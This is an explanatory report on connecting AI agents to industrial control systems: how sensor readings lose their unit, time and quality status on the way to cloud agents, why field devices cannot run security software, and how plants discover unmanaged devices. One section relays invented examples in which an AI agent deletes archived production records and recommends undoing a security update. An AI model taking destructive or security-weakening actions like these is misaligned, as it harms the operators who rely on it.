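# Connecting AI Agents to Industrial Control Systems: Unclassified Sensors and Unvalidated Device Data

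## Industrial control systems and the AI agents being connected to them

An industrial control system (ICS) is the set of sensors, controllers, operator screens and networks that runs an industrial process, such as a bottling line, a refinery or a waterworks. It is a type of operational technology (OT), which covers any programmable system that monitors or changes something physical, as distinct from information technology (IT), which handles records and messages. Manufacturers and utilities have begun to connect this equipment to AI agents, which are programs that use an AI model to interpret data, choose steps and carry them out through tools. The agents often run in a cloud provider's data center, far from the plant. They rely on readings from devices that often cannot run security software, may not be listed in any inventory, and can seldom prove that a reading is correct.

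### From a tank to the business network

Engineers commonly describe a plant in layers using the Purdue model, named after the American university where it originated. The height of liquid in a single tank can show how the layers fit together.

At level 0, a sensor at the bottom of the tank measures the pressure of the liquid above it and outputs an electric current that rises with the level. By a common convention, 4 milliamps means an empty tank and 20 means a full one, so 13.9 milliamps means the tank is 62 percent full. The current goes to a programmable logic controller (PLC) at level 1, a rugged computer that reads sensors and controls motors and valves by fixed logic, many times a second. Suppose the setpoint, or target level, is 70 percent. The PLC compares the two values and keeps the inlet valve open because the level is below the setpoint.

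The operator screen, at level 2, shows the number from the PLC as a bar, with an alarm at perhaps 90 percent. An operator can change the setpoint there. At level 3, which serves the whole site, a historian (a database of time-stamped process readings) stores the 62 percent under a short label such as LT-101. The production planning system looks it up to check that there is enough liquid for the next batch. Levels 4 and 5 are the business networks, where purchasing and accounts staff see the same measurement as 31 cubic meters of stock if the tank's capacity is 50 cubic meters. They can't tell from that figure which sensor produced it or whether the sensor was working.

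### Control, supervision and safety

The PLC and its valve form a control loop, which repeatedly measures, compares and corrects without human intervention. The loop can keep running even if the computers above level 1 fail. At levels 2 and 3, operators and their software supervise many loops at once, respond to alarms and change setpoints. They work more slowly than the loop, over seconds to hours. A safety instrumented system is separate from both the control loop and the supervisory systems. It has its own sensors, logic and valves or switches, and it brings the process to a safe state when a measurement passes a limit. On the tank, it might consist of a float switch near the rim that closes a second valve on the inlet pipe.

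The float switch is kept separate in case the level sensor fails. If the sensor sticks at 62 percent, the PLC keeps filling toward 70, the operator's screen looks normal, and the historian records a steady level. The liquid rises until it reaches the float switch, the only device here that does not rely on the faulty reading.

In operational technology (OT), "safety" means physical safety. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and eight other agencies, uses the word only in that sense and gives dams, wastewater treatment and vehicle traffic as examples of what OT controls. Continuous operation is almost as important, partly because a stopped process is slow to restart. An IT department can wipe an infected laptop and reinstall its software, but it can't restore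 a furnace that way. According to SANS, a cybersecurity training and research organization, staff must check the state of each device and of the process, and coordinate with safety engineers, before restarting a production line. In one SANS survey, nearly one in five incidents took more than a month to fix.

In SANS's 2026 survey of 696 practitioners, 72 percent of cyber incidents caused downtime, according to *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (Zorz, 2026). Only 15 percent of respondents said their critical processes could sustain safe production by hand for more than 48 hours, and 40 percent did not know. Security chiefs, in a smaller sample, were far more confident, and all who answered expected the plant to keep running if attackers took over its IT. *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds* (Muncaster, 2026) adds that the share of respondents reporting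 an incident that affected safety rose from 8 to 13 percent in a year, and that the longest shutdown lasted a year. The figures on manual operation matter most for anyone connecting an agent, because a plant that plans to run by hand when its AI fails may be unable to do so.

A stoppage also does more damage when a plant keeps little stock. Just-in-time production, which Toyota developed in Japan after the Second World War, means making and delivering parts only as the next step needs them. In its classic form, a worker who starts a new bin of parts sends back the card that came with it as an order for another bin. The method frees money and floor space, and it exposes defects early because a bad part reaches the next step within hours instead of sitting in a warehouse. But when one machine or supplier stops, the steps after it soon run out of parts. Where sensor counts and planning software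 have replaced the card, a wrong count can also stop a line.

### How an agent differs from older automation

Plants have automated decisions for decades. PLCs commonly run ladder logic, a programming style in which each rung of a ladder-shaped diagram holds a rule, such as "if the level is below 70 percent and the pump is healthy, open the valve". The same inputs always give the same output, and an engineer can read and test every rule. Plants have also long used predictive models. A model trained on past vibration readings, for example, might estimate the chance that a pump will fail within 30 days. A person or a fixed rule then determines the response.

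An agent takes over part of that last step. Given the task of keeping a line supplied, it might query the historian for the tank's level, look up the pump's repair record, check when the next delivery is due, and place an order, without anyone having specified that sequence beforehand. Many agents also run on a large language model (LLM), an AI model that works from instructions in ordinary language. CISA points out that engineers usually build some randomness into such models, so the same inputs need not produce the same response. An engineer who wires a sensor to a PLC can therefore find every rule that uses the reading, but one who gives an agent access to a historian cannot list in advance what the agent will do with the data.

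The agencies' guidance also sets out where AI typically sits in the Purdue model:

| Purdue level | Equipment in the tank example | AI uses that CISA lists |
|---|---|---|
| 0, field devices | Level sensor, inlet valve | A source of data for training models and for spotting deviations |
| 1, local controllers | PLC | Small pre-trained models in some newer controllers, for example to detect local anomalies |
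| 2, local supervision | Operator screen | Predictive models that look for early signs of equipment trouble and alert operators |
| 3, site-wide supervision | Historian, production planning system | Maintenance predictions, recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5, business networks | Purchasing and accounts systems | LLMs and agents that improve workflows, joint analysis of OT and IT data |

In this picture, agents belong at the top and work on data the plant has exported, but this may be changing quickly. Lee (2026), in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first*, describes operators moving AI from supporting roles into the control loop, with some exploring agents in battery, solar and wind farms and in mining. Lee runs Dragos, which sells security monitoring for such sites, and does not say how many operators are doing this. An agent's level in the table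 is also a poor guide to what it can affect. If an agent on the business network has permission to change the tank's setpoint, it can move the valve at level 0.

### Three routes of connection

Some plants connect an agent through a deliberate project. Krans and Idzikowski, who work for the automation firm ACS, describe a typical early case in *Agentic AI in OT* (2026). An agent tracks a machine's performance, finds that failures follow the number of operating cycles rather than elapsed time, and recommends servicing by cycle count. An operator then reviews the evidence and decides. The project team also has to decide where the agent runs. Hosting it in the plant keeps sensitive data on site and shortens delays, which matters for jobs such as inspecting products by camera, but it can cost more and is harder to run. A cloud service offers computing power on demand and suits the slow work of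 searching historical data, but using one sends production data outside the organization's control.

Plants also acquire AI in products they buy for other reasons. According to CISA, some OT devices now come with AI built in and may need an internet connection for it to work. IIoT World, a trade site, lists Siemens's Maintenance Copilot and a Rockwell quality-management system with image recognition among the products already in use. A factory could acquire such a feature when it replaces a controller or renews a license, without anyone there having considered whether to use AI. Markovic (2026), in *AI has ended the assumption that an obscure OT device is a safe one*, reports that SANS found these systems typically combine an AI platform, a cloud host and an automation vendor, and that no single party documents whether the combination can send commands to the control system.

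The remaining route requires no purchase. An engineer installs an AI tool on a laptop to write reports or read logs, and the tool works inside the engineer's logged-in session, so it can reach every operator screen, shared drive and remote-access portal that the engineer can open. MBTmag's *Ready or Not, AI Agents Are Here for OT*, an opinion piece, gives two invented examples. In one, an engineer asks an agent to speed up a slow laptop, and it deletes large, idle files that turn out to be archived production records on a shared drive. In the other, a technician who has lost a remote connection follows an agent's advice to undo a recent update, which restores the connection but reopens the security hole that the update had closed. Both examples involve legitimate permissions and no attacker. Krans and Idzikowski report that engineers and operators are already experimenting with AI tools on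 their own, often without clear rules from their employers. Surveys of deployments probably miss most of this use, since managers can only report what they know about.

### The case for connecting agents

In the 2026 survey behind the Manufacturing Leadership Council's *Survey: Smart Factories Enter the Execution Era*, operational efficiency was the benefit that most respondents hoped for from smart factories, followed closely by speed and flexibility, and by lower costs. The council is part of the National Association of Manufacturers, an American trade body.

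Automation engineers argue more specifically that people miss connections between signals, a problem Krans and Idzikowski call the "context gap". A plant produces more signals than its staff can relate to one another, and the signals that explain a fault often belong to different systems. In their example, electrical noise from a new welder on a production line occasionally makes another machine fail. The evidence is in the data from the start, but an operator might take a long time to connect the two. In another case, the building's temperature, which staff treat as a matter of comfort, throws off measurements and so affects product quality. An agent that reads both systems could find such links early. This argument is reasonable, but the agent's conclusions would depend on every signal it combines, including those that are poorly labeled or wrong.

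Automation World's *Will 2026 Be the Year AI Moves from Possibility to Production in Manufacturing?* (2026) presents AI as an answer to volatile supply chains and persistent labor shortages. SANS's survey supports the point about labor. Muncaster reports that a third of organizations are deploying AI or automation tools to make up for possible staff shortages, and that 68 percent said losing one or two key people would delay or seriously endanger their security and incident response. *Frontier Technologies in Industrial Operations*, by BCG and the World Economic Forum, goes furthest and predicts "near-autonomous operations" in which workers become orchestrators who step in when judgment or creativity is needed. Lee says that boards, executives and investors are pushing companies to adopt AI, which leaves less time for testing.

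Most evidence of realized benefits comes from surveys of buyers. Deloitte found in its 2026 manufacturing survey that 84 percent of manufacturers already draw measurable value from AI, although they have scaled up only 20 percent of their use cases. In the same research, 79 percent named operational disruption as a risk. These answers concern AI in general, so they don't show how much of the value or worry comes from agents.

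### How far adoption has gone

Estimates of AI adoption vary widely with what the survey counts. Claroty's *New Research Finds 58% of Cyber-Physical System Operators Say a Cyberattack Has...* (2026) reports that 70 percent of organizations use AI in operational environments, based on a survey of 2,000 business and technology leaders. Claroty sells security for those environments, and its figure can include almost any kind of AI. The Manufacturing Leadership Council asked about particular tools and found that 76 percent of manufacturers use vision systems and 66 percent use machine learning. Both kinds of tool predate AI agents, and they mostly inspect and predict.

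Reported use of AI agents is much lower. Deloitte's *From vision to value* cites an early 2025 survey by the same council in which 6 percent of manufacturers were using agentic AI and 24 percent expected to be within two years. IIoT World states that 28 percent had put agents into production as of 2025. The 6 and 28 percent figures are hard to reconcile unless IIoT World uses a looser definition of an agent, and the council's figure is the safer one to use. Nozomi Networks' *Less than 8% of OT and ICS Companies Have Robust AI Deployment* (2026), a press release on a vendor-sponsored survey by Takepoint Research, reports agentic AI in production at 5.0 percent of respondents and in pilots or proofs of concept at 16.2 percent. Those figures cover only agents used to defend OT networks, so they don't measure how many agents help to run production.

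Krans and Idzikowski place most industrial deployments in an early phase, in which agents monitor the process and notify people. In the next phase, agents recommend changes, which engineers first test on a simulated copy of the process. Agents that rewrite control logic on their own remain a distant goal. The first two phases overlap, since their example of monitoring ends with the agent recommending a new maintenance schedule. The distinction between advice and control is clearer because it depends on whether the software can write to the control system.

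In a separate 2026 survey on AI threats, SANS asked whether AI deployments could send data or commands to the control system. The results are the closest to independent figures, although SANS (2026) presented them jointly with a marketing director from OPSWAT, a security vendor. Markovic reports that 37 percent of organizations have deployed or are piloting AI for OT automation, production optimization or process control. Of the AI deployments already in operation, 26 percent can send data or commands to the control system, usually through the cloud, and for another 26 percent the respondents did not know. If those deployments all fall within the 37 percent, at most about one organization in ten has AI that it knows can write to its controls, and about as many cannot tell. The question covered all kinds of AI, so the share with agents that can write to controls must be smaller.

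The uncertainty is arguably more worrying than the total. An attacker who took over such a path could push a setpoint beyond what the equipment can withstand, or change it too fast for the process to follow and cause an unplanned shutdown. Yet according to Nozomi Networks, only 11.9 percent of respondents to the Takepoint survey had drawn up and reviewed a formal map of the AI decisions that could directly affect a physical process, a safety system or plant operations.

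## Why industrial devices cannot run security software, and how their readings reach cloud AI

An office laptop usually runs endpoint security software, which watches what other programs do, blocks known attacks and reports to a central management system. Most of the equipment around the tank runs no such software. People in the trade often say that such devices "cannot run security software", a phrase that covers several different obstacles, some of which a plant could remove.

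### What stands in the way

*Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's main reference on the subject, describes most of the obstacles to running security software on industrial devices. The simplest is that manufacturers give a controller enough memory and computing power for the process it runs, and may leave none for a security program. Many such systems also lack encryption, error logs or even passwords, and adding them later may be impossible. Security vendors write endpoint software mainly for Windows, macOS and Linux, but many industrial devices run a proprietary operating system, and the smallest have none.

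Security software can make a control device respond too late. Suppose a PLC must read its inputs, run its logic and set its outputs within 10 milliseconds each cycle, and the logic takes 7. If a security program used the processor for 5 milliseconds to scan a file, the PLC would send its valve command late, and many PLCs treat a late cycle as a fault and stop. Nobody would notice the same delay on an office computer. NIST treats any security measure that impairs safety as unacceptable.

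Other obstacles are legal or contractual. After a software change, a plant may have to revalidate the system, which means retesting that it works as approved. The plant often has to schedule the outage days or weeks ahead. Some vendors' license and service agreements forbid third-party security products, and a plant that installs one without approval can lose support that may be available only from that vendor.

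These limits persist because industrial devices stay in service for a long time. NIST puts the typical life of OT at 10 to 15 years, and sometimes longer, compared with three to five for IT. A plant that bought a controller unable to run security software in 2020 may still be using it in 2035, when its manufacturer may no longer fix flaws.

A device cannot host endpoint security software if it lacks a compatible operating system or enough memory, computing power or electricity, or if running the software would make it miss its deadlines. If the only obstacle is a contract, certificate or warranty, the device could host the software but its owner is not allowed to install it. The security team has equally little visibility into the device in both cases, but a contract can be changed without replacing the hardware.

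### Four devices

| Device | Memory and power | Operating system | Timing | Contract or certificate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4–20 mA pressure transmitter | Almost none to spare | None, or fixed built-in software | Minor | Matters in safety systems | Cannot |
| PLC | Little to spare | Usually proprietary | Decisive | Often matters | Usually cannot |
| Wireless vibration sensor | Limited by the battery | Fixed built-in software | Minor | Sometimes matters | Cannot |
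| Windows operator station | Enough | General-purpose | Rarely matters | Decisive | Could, but may not |

The pressure transmitter measures the tank's level. In its common form, one pair of wires both powers the device and carries its signal, so when the tank is empty the whole device has to run on 4 milliamps. It has no network address, so a management system cannot reach it. Newer transmitters contain a small processor but are still far less capable than a laptop. In Control Global's *Cybersecurity regulations assume a security posture for Level 0 devices*, Joe Weiss, an engineer who specializes in control-system security, describes a test by a study group of the International Society of Automation. The group found that a modern wired pressure transmitter, built for safety systems, could not meet most of the society's security requirements for industrial components. Weiss concludes that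 field sensors in general have no means of authentication, but a test of one device cannot establish that.

A PLC has a processor, a network address and an operating system, so whether it can run security software depends on the PLC model. CISA's guidance notes that some newer controllers run small AI models, and a controller with the capacity for that may also have enough for a security program. Timing and the vendor's consent would then be the remaining obstacles.

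A technician typically attaches the wireless vibration sensor to the housing of a pump or motor, where it has to run for years on one battery. It wakes, takes a brief measurement, sends the result by radio and goes back to sleep. A security program that ran continuously would drain the battery. Unlike the transmitter, this sensor has a digital connection that an attacker could try to use, and its protection depends almost entirely on what the manufacturer built in, which may be little. Chigullapally, Vittala and colleagues (2026) write in *Downsides of Smartness Across Edge-Cloud Continuum in Modern Industry* that many connected industrial devices leave the factory with default passwords and limited means of updating.

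The operator station, which displays the tank, is an ordinary Windows computer with the memory and operating system to run security software. Ordinary Windows malware can infect it, so the ban on security software does more harm here than on the other three devices. Saying the station "cannot" run this software is misleading, because the plant can ask the vendor to test and approve a product, or make approval a condition of the next contract.

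### What the Cyber Resilience Act changes

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security requirements for hardware and software that can connect to a device or network. Its main obligations apply to products sold in the EU from December 11, 2027, and require manufacturers to assess a product's security risks, design it accordingly and deal with vulnerabilities throughout a support period. Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act 24-Hour Reporting Duties Start September 11, 2026* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that manufacturers must now report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, including those in products already on the market.

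The support period must last at least five years unless customers are likely to use the product for less time. Five years is short for a device with a service life of 10 to 15 years. However, according to another law firm's summary, Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), the European Commission expects the period to reflect how long customers will use the product, so the maker of a typical PLC would probably struggle to justify five years. The Act does not require manufacturers to make products that can run a customer's own security software, so a new transmitter may be safer than its predecessor and still be an unmanaged device.

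The Cyber Resilience Act leaves most installed equipment as it is. According to the European Commission's *FAQs on the Cyber Resilience Act* (2025), the main requirements apply to a product sold before they take effect in 2027 only if someone substantially modifies it afterward, for example with an update that adds a new function. Even then, Orrick reports, the manufacturer need not bring the entire product into compliance. So if attackers exploit a flaw in a ten-year-old PLC, its maker must tell the authorities but has no duty under the Act to fix the flaw. The Act also exempts spare parts that are identical to the originals, so a plant can keep fitting the same weak component into an old machine.

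A plain 4–20 mA transmitter probably falls outside the Cyber Resilience Act. The draft of the European Commission's *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026) excludes electrical signals that carry no digitally encoded information, and Orrick's summary shows that the final version of July 2026 kept this test. The draft does not mention 4–20 mA devices by name, but an analog current contains no digital code. The Commission's FAQs give a sensor that sends digital messages to a PLC as an example of a data connection, so a transmitter that adds digital messages to the same wires, as many newer ones do, would probably be in scope.

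Weiss argued in Control Global in December 2025 that the Act demands authentication, logging and other functions that field sensors can't provide, and that this would disrupt supply chains. The later, non-binding guidance makes such disruption less likely. If a requirement is incompatible with the nature of a product, the manufacturer can document the problem and reduce the risk in another way. A device may also use an older, less secure protocol if it has to work with systems that support nothing else. But this flexibility also lets manufacturers keep selling sensors that have no way to prove the origin of a reading.

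If the vibration sensor needs its manufacturer's cloud service to perform one of its functions, that service counts as part of the product, but an AI agent that another company hosts and the plant only uses over the internet generally does not.

### From the sensor to the agent

A reading from the tank goes through several conversions before a cloud agent can use it, and information can drop out at each one.

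**The analog signal.** The sensor's 13.9-milliamp signal reaches the PLC with no unit, time or name. The PLC identifies the sensor only by the terminal its wires connect to, so if an electrician swaps two pairs during a repair, the level of one tank appears under the name of another. The signal does provide a crude fault check. An empty tank still produces 4 milliamps, so a current of zero means a broken wire or a failed sensor.

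**Conversion in the PLC.** The PLC measures the current and converts it to a percentage:

level = (current − 4) ÷ 16 × 100

The result is correct only if the sensor's range matches the tank. Suppose the tank is 5 meters tall and a technician replaces its sensor, set for 0 to 5 meters, with a spare set for 0 to 6.2. When the liquid stands at 3.1 meters, the spare sends 12 milliamps and the PLC calculates 50 percent instead of 62. The figure is steady and plausible, and the error passes to every later system. The PLC program may also smooth the signal, which hides brief spikes. It often stores the result in a numbered memory location, with the unit recorded only in an engineer's documentation.

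**The gateway.** A gateway is a computer that reads devices in their own protocols and passes the data on in a standard one. Krans and Idzikowski also recommend gateways for security, because older devices then don't have to be directly exposed to the wider network. A gateway that reads the PLC once a second can miss a pressure surge that lasts a tenth of a second. If the PLC supplies no time stamp, the gateway adds its own, which shows when it collected the value, not when the sensor measured it. Engineers usually name the values in the gateway too, and a typing error in a list of several hundred can assign a reading to the wrong machine.

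The vibration sensor sends its readings to its gateway by radio, without a PLC. NIST describes such systems in three tiers: an edge tier of devices and gateways, a platform tier that processes the data, often in the cloud, and an enterprise tier of applications. The edge tier can process data too. A battery-powered sensor that takes 10,000 samples in a second can save power by sending one figure for the overall strength of the vibration. An agent can tell from that figure that a pump is shaking more than it did last month, but not whether the cause is a worn bearing or a loose bolt, because the sensor didn't send the frequency data needed to distinguish them.

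Gateways commonly send readings by OPC UA or MQTT. OPC UA is an industrial standard that can keep a reading together with its context. The OPC Foundation's *DataValue*, part of the standard, defines a reading as a value, a status code for its quality, a source time stamp and a server time stamp. MQTT is a lighter protocol in which a device publishes messages under a topic name and a central server forwards them to subscribers. The system's designer decides what each MQTT message contains, and can include the unit, time and quality or send only a bare number such as "62".

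The first two bits of an OPC UA status code give the overall severity, which is good, uncertain or bad. The rest can give a reason. The OPC Foundation's *Data Access status codes* lists the reasons that apply to device data, and several of them could accompany the same number:

| Severity | Reason | What the tank's reading would be |
|---|---|---|
| Good | No special conditions | 62, from the sensor |
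| Good | Local override | 62, entered by hand, typically with the sensor disconnected |
| Uncertain | Communication failed, last value still usable | 62, from before the connection failed |
| Uncertain | Calibration fault | 62, possibly inaccurate |
| Uncertain | Simulated value | 62, from a simulation |
| Bad | Sensor failure | No value |

A reading marked "bad" is in one respect the least dangerous, because the server has to send an empty value, so there is no number to misuse. "Good" guarantees less than the word suggests. It covers values that someone typed in, and the OPC Foundation's *StatusCode assigned to a value* requires a server to return it if the server doesn't support status information at all. PLC programmers can also set the code themselves. Documentation from Beckhoff, a German automation company, describes a variable that changes a reading's status from a communication error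 to good when a zero is written to it. This lets a program report faults that the server can't detect, but a careless program could also hide faults.

**The historian or cloud store.** To save space, many historians store a new value only if it differs from the last one by more than a set amount. With a threshold of 1 percentage point, the historian does not record a dip of half a point. When a user asks about a time between two stored points, many historians may estimate the value by drawing a straight line between them. According to Cognite's *Reference*, the list of status codes for its cloud store of industrial data, the store assumes that a reading without a status is good. By default, it omits bad readings from its answers and treats uncertain ones as bad, unless the user chooses to treat them as good. Two agents with different settings can therefore retrieve different histories of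 the same tank.

An agent usually gets data by calling a tool, a small program that runs a query and returns the result as text. Many developers provide tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024 for connecting AI models to data and software. An MCP server in front of the historian might offer a tool that takes the label LT-101 and returns the latest value. MCP standardizes how the agent finds and calls the tool, but the developer decides what the tool returns. Under MCP, it may return only "62" or include the unit, time, status and sensor location.

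A sensor that reports once a second produces 86,400 readings a day, which is too much text for an agent to read efficiently, so a tool may return averages instead. An hourly average tank level of 62 percent could mean that the level held steady or that it swung between 40 and 84 percent, and the agent may have no way to recover that detail. CISA encourages plants to push data out to AI systems instead of giving those systems standing access to the OT network. An agent in that arrangement can query only the exported copy of the data.

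### How an uncertain reading becomes a bare number

Suppose the gateway loses its connection to the tank's PLC at 9:10. The last reading was 62 percent, or 31 cubic meters. The OPC UA server on the gateway keeps supplying 62 but changes the status to uncertain, with communication failure as the reason. Meanwhile, a batch draws liquid faster than the inlet valve can replace it. By 10:00 the tank is at 37 percent, or 18.5 cubic meters.

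The time stamp does not show that such a reading is old. Under the OPC Foundation's rules, the server time stamp shows when the server last checked the connection, and the time at which the value was last known to be true is no longer available. At 10:00, for example, the server supplies a level from 9:10 with a time stamp of 10:00.

A script copies the reading to a cloud store every minute. Each record has only three fields, for the label, time and value, so the reading's status is lost. The OPC UA standard requires any client, including this script, to check a reading's severity before using it, but the script's author saw the script as a means of transport and left quality to whoever would use the data. If the store follows the same rule as Cognite's, it then treats the reading as good.

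At 10:01, a planning agent checks whether the tank can supply the next batch, which needs 25 cubic meters. The tool returns "62". The agent calculates that the tank holds 31 cubic meters and approves the batch, which will run 6.5 cubic meters short unless the tank refills in time. This error occurred even though nobody falsified anything and the number itself never changed.

The OPC Foundation defines the lost status, "uncertain", as a warning that a result might not suit some purposes. A level that is 50 minutes old is recent enough for a monthly stock report, but not for deciding whether to start a batch. The server has no information about how a reading will be used, so the warning has to reach the user, in this case the agent. A fourth field in the record would have preserved it. With the status intact and Cognite's default settings, the store would probably have left out every reading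 after 9:10, and anyone who looked at the times would have seen the gap. A separate check, such as comparing the level with the flow out of the tank, might also have caught the error.

### Why plants use these devices anyway

Agents depend on these devices because nothing else records the physical process. Purchasing records show how much liquid the plant bought, and the production plan shows how much it should have used, but neither reveals a leak. Years of readings are especially useful. Chigullapally and colleagues describe a model that learned from three years of readings from an industrial press and predicted failures up to a month in advance. Its inputs were electric current, hydraulic oil level, pressure, motor speed and temperature, all from ordinary sensors. Krans and Idzikowski also consider a plant's historical data valuable for training agents, provided that someone vets the data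 instead of feeding in every signal.

Exporting the data has also become easy. NIST describes how inexpensive network and wireless equipment has been replacing older proprietary technology. A gateway can often read a PLC through an existing port. It installs nothing on the PLC and needs no spare memory there, so most of the obstacles that keep security software off the device do not prevent a plant from exporting its data. A plant can often connect a 15-year-old PLC to a cloud agent while production continues, but it has to wait for a planned shutdown to replace that PLC with a better-protected model.

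## Agentless discovery: how unmanaged devices are found and classified

A plant that feeds readings to a cloud AI agent needs to know which devices produced them. Endpoint security software can report the make, version and user of each office laptop. An unmanaged device sends no such report because neither endpoint software nor a central management system controls it. Plants therefore rely on agentless discovery, which finds and identifies devices without installing software on them. The "agent" in this term means endpoint software, not an AI agent.

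### What it means to know a device

Managers and vendors often say that a plant "has visibility" of its devices. The phrase covers four different states of knowledge, shown here for the PLC that controls the tank:

| State | What the plant knows | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Seen on the network | Something at a certain network address sends messages | It could be a controller, a printer or an intruder's laptop |
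| Identified | It is a Siemens controller of a certain model | The plant may own twenty of them and not know which one this is |
| Classified | It fills the tank in building 2, the production department owns it, and its failure would stop a line | The level it reports may be false |
| Trusted as a data source | Its level readings have passed stated checks for a stated use | A reading that passes every check can still be wrong |

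Network traffic can show that a device exists and often what model it is. Its function and owner usually have to be found in drawings or maintenance records, or by asking somebody who knows the plant. Whether to trust the device has to be decided for each use, and better network tools do not settle that. Weiss, who calls network security "necessary but not sufficient" in Control Global's *Why kinetic cyberattacks need to be taken seriously*, argues that monitoring the network cannot show whether a signal is correct.

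A plant may reach these states out of order. For example, the historian may hold ten years of readings from the tank's level sensor, LT-101, even though no network tool has ever detected it. An unclassified sensor is one that is known to exist, or whose data is in use, but whose type, location, owner or function nobody can establish. The term does not refer to government secrecy.

### Listening to copied traffic

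A network switch normally passes each message only to the port where the recipient is connected. A technician can monitor the traffic by setting a spare port to receive copies of what passes through the others, or by fitting a tap, a small device that copies everything on one cable. A computer then reads the copies. The addresses identify the devices, the protocols suggest what each device does, and some messages include a model name or software version. Over days or weeks, the computer also records which devices exchange messages.

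This method adds no traffic, so it is the least likely to disrupt a controller. Installing the equipment carries a small risk because an in-line probe can briefly disconnect part of a system. NIST suggests installing it during planned downtime.

The main weakness of a listening tool is coverage, because it misses devices that are silent while it listens and traffic that does not pass the point where it is attached. *Safe Active Scanning for Energy Delivery Systems* (Helms, Salazar and colleagues, 2017), a study by three US national laboratories, notes that plants can afford only a limited number of these points. The problem is worse in factories than in offices. According to *Efficient Passive ICS Device Discovery and Identification by MAC Address Correlation* (Niedermaier, Hanka and colleagues, 2019), industrial networks contain many small groups of devices joined by simple switches. A PLC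 and its operator screen could exchange messages across one of these switches for years without a listening tool elsewhere receiving any of them.

Counting rules in commercial tools also affect what a device list contains. According to Microsoft's product documentation, *Overview of device discovery*, the tool lists each device by its combination of network and hardware addresses, counts a rack of modules as one device, and marks an OT device as inactive after 60 days without network activity. A boiler controller that runs only in winter could therefore drop out of the count every summer.

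### Reading switch and address tables

Managed switches, which an administrator can log in to, record which hardware address last sent a message through each port. Routers keep a similar table that pairs hardware addresses with network addresses. A technician or a program logs in, copies both tables and matches them.

The resulting list of addresses also gives a clue to each device's location, which listening rarely provides. If port 7 leads to the cabinet beside the tank, a device on port 7 is probably in or near that cabinet. The tables contain little information about a device's make and none about its function. Switches usually delete an entry after a few minutes of silence, so a single copy of the table misses quiet devices, and repeated copies find more of them. Simple switches have no readable table, and every device behind one appears on the same port of the next managed switch.

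Reading a switch's tables puts a little load on the switch and none on the controllers. The US laboratory report *Penetration Testing of Industrial Control Systems* (Duggan, 2005) recommended reading these tables, examining router settings, tracing cables by hand and listening to network traffic rather than scanning.

### Querying devices, and what scans have disturbed

An active tool sends messages and studies the replies. The simplest form, a ping sweep, sends a short message to every address in a range to see which ones respond. A port scan goes further and tries the numbered channels on which a device might offer a service. In the gentlest version that Helms and colleagues tested, the scanner requests a connection, notes whether the device accepts, and never completes it.

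Querying a device in its own industrial protocol is more selective. If a device appears to be a Siemens PLC, a tool can contact it on port 102 and request its hardware model and serial number. The tool can query devices that use Modbus, an old and widely used industrial protocol, on port 502. It may also find devices behind a Modbus server that never communicate directly with the rest of the network. These queries can identify a device precisely, but a device won't respond if it is in sleep mode, behind a firewall or using a different protocol.

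Active methods are more accurate than listening, according to *A Taxonomy for Contrasting Industrial Control Systems Asset Discovery Tools* (2022), but a message to the wrong port, or too many messages, can put a controller into stop mode. Helms and colleagues explain that programmers wrote many older control applications for private networks where they knew every type of message in advance, so an unexpected message can crash the software that handles it. A native query should be safer because the device expects messages of that kind. However, the *Taxonomy* found no detailed information on whether any of the tools it examined could safely query OT devices.

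NIST describes three accidents of this kind:

- During a ping sweep of a network that controlled nine-foot robotic arms, an arm whose controller had been in standby swung through about 180 degrees.
- A ping sweep to compile an inventory froze a system that controlled chip production and ruined $50,000 worth of wafers.
- Consultants testing the security of a gas utility's office network strayed into a part connected to its control system. The control system locked up, and the utility could not send gas through its pipelines for four hours.

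All three accounts come from Duggan, who says the person in the room with the robotic arm was standing out of its reach. Duggan gives no companies, devices, or dates. Helms and colleagues traced the literature's warnings about scanning and found that most papers reporting problems relied on Duggan's account. The only other source with details of the accidents was an incident database, which dated two to 1998 and the other to 2004. The accidents are plausible, but they are old, and the published accounts do not establish what failed inside each controller.

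A better-documented failure shows that network traffic alone can crash a controller. In 2006, two water pumps failed at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama after their controllers stopped responding, and staff had to shut down a reactor by hand. NIST reports that the controllers crashed in later tests when they received too much network traffic. No scan was involved, but a heavy scan produces the same excess traffic.

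Helms and colleagues then tested the danger of scanning on 38 devices from energy systems, with scans that ranged from gentle to deliberately aggressive. One device malfunctioned and needed a reboot. They concluded that active scanning was unlikely to harm the safety and resilience of energy systems, and both of the companies they interviewed already scanned routinely, with some minor trouble. This result is less reassuring for a plant than for a single device. At the same failure rate of 1 in 38, or 2.6 percent, a plant with 500 devices would have about 13 reboots, and a reboot that is harmless in a laboratory could stop a production line. The sample is also so small that the true rate could be as high as 14 percent.

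Helms and colleagues cite a warning from an electricity-industry security group that systems from before 2005 are more likely to react badly to discovery tools. Most of those systems should be gone by now, but a plant with an incomplete inventory can't be sure it has none. NIST advises plants to try a discovery tool on offline equipment before using it on a running system, but a plant can do this only for models it knows it has.

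### Reading the controller's project file

An engineer writes a PLC's program on a workstation and saves it in a project file, along with a description of the hardware. Discovery software can open a copy of the file and list the PLC's modules, the terminals in use and the name attached to each memory location. For the tank, the file might show that terminal 3 receives LT-101, a level signal with a range of 0 to 5 meters.

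A project file can therefore list ordinary wired sensors, which the other three methods cannot do. *Foundations for OT Cybersecurity* (2025), a guide to OT inventories by CISA and eight partner agencies, recommends considering "configuration specifications", maintenance records and vendor manuals as extra sources of information. It does not describe how to extract data from project files.

The file records what an engineer intended when someone last saved it. If a technician has since replaced the sensor with a spare configured for 0 to 6.2 meters, the file still gives the old range. The file may also omit emergency changes made directly on the PLC and equipment that was never part of the project, such as a vibration sensor with its own gateway. File formats differ between vendors, so the software needs a separate reader for each.

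Reading a backup copy disturbs nothing, while downloading the program from a running PLC is an active query with the usual risks. A central collection of project files also needs strong protection, because Lee reports that groups targeting industrial sites steal configuration files to learn how a process works.

### One identification, from an address to a label

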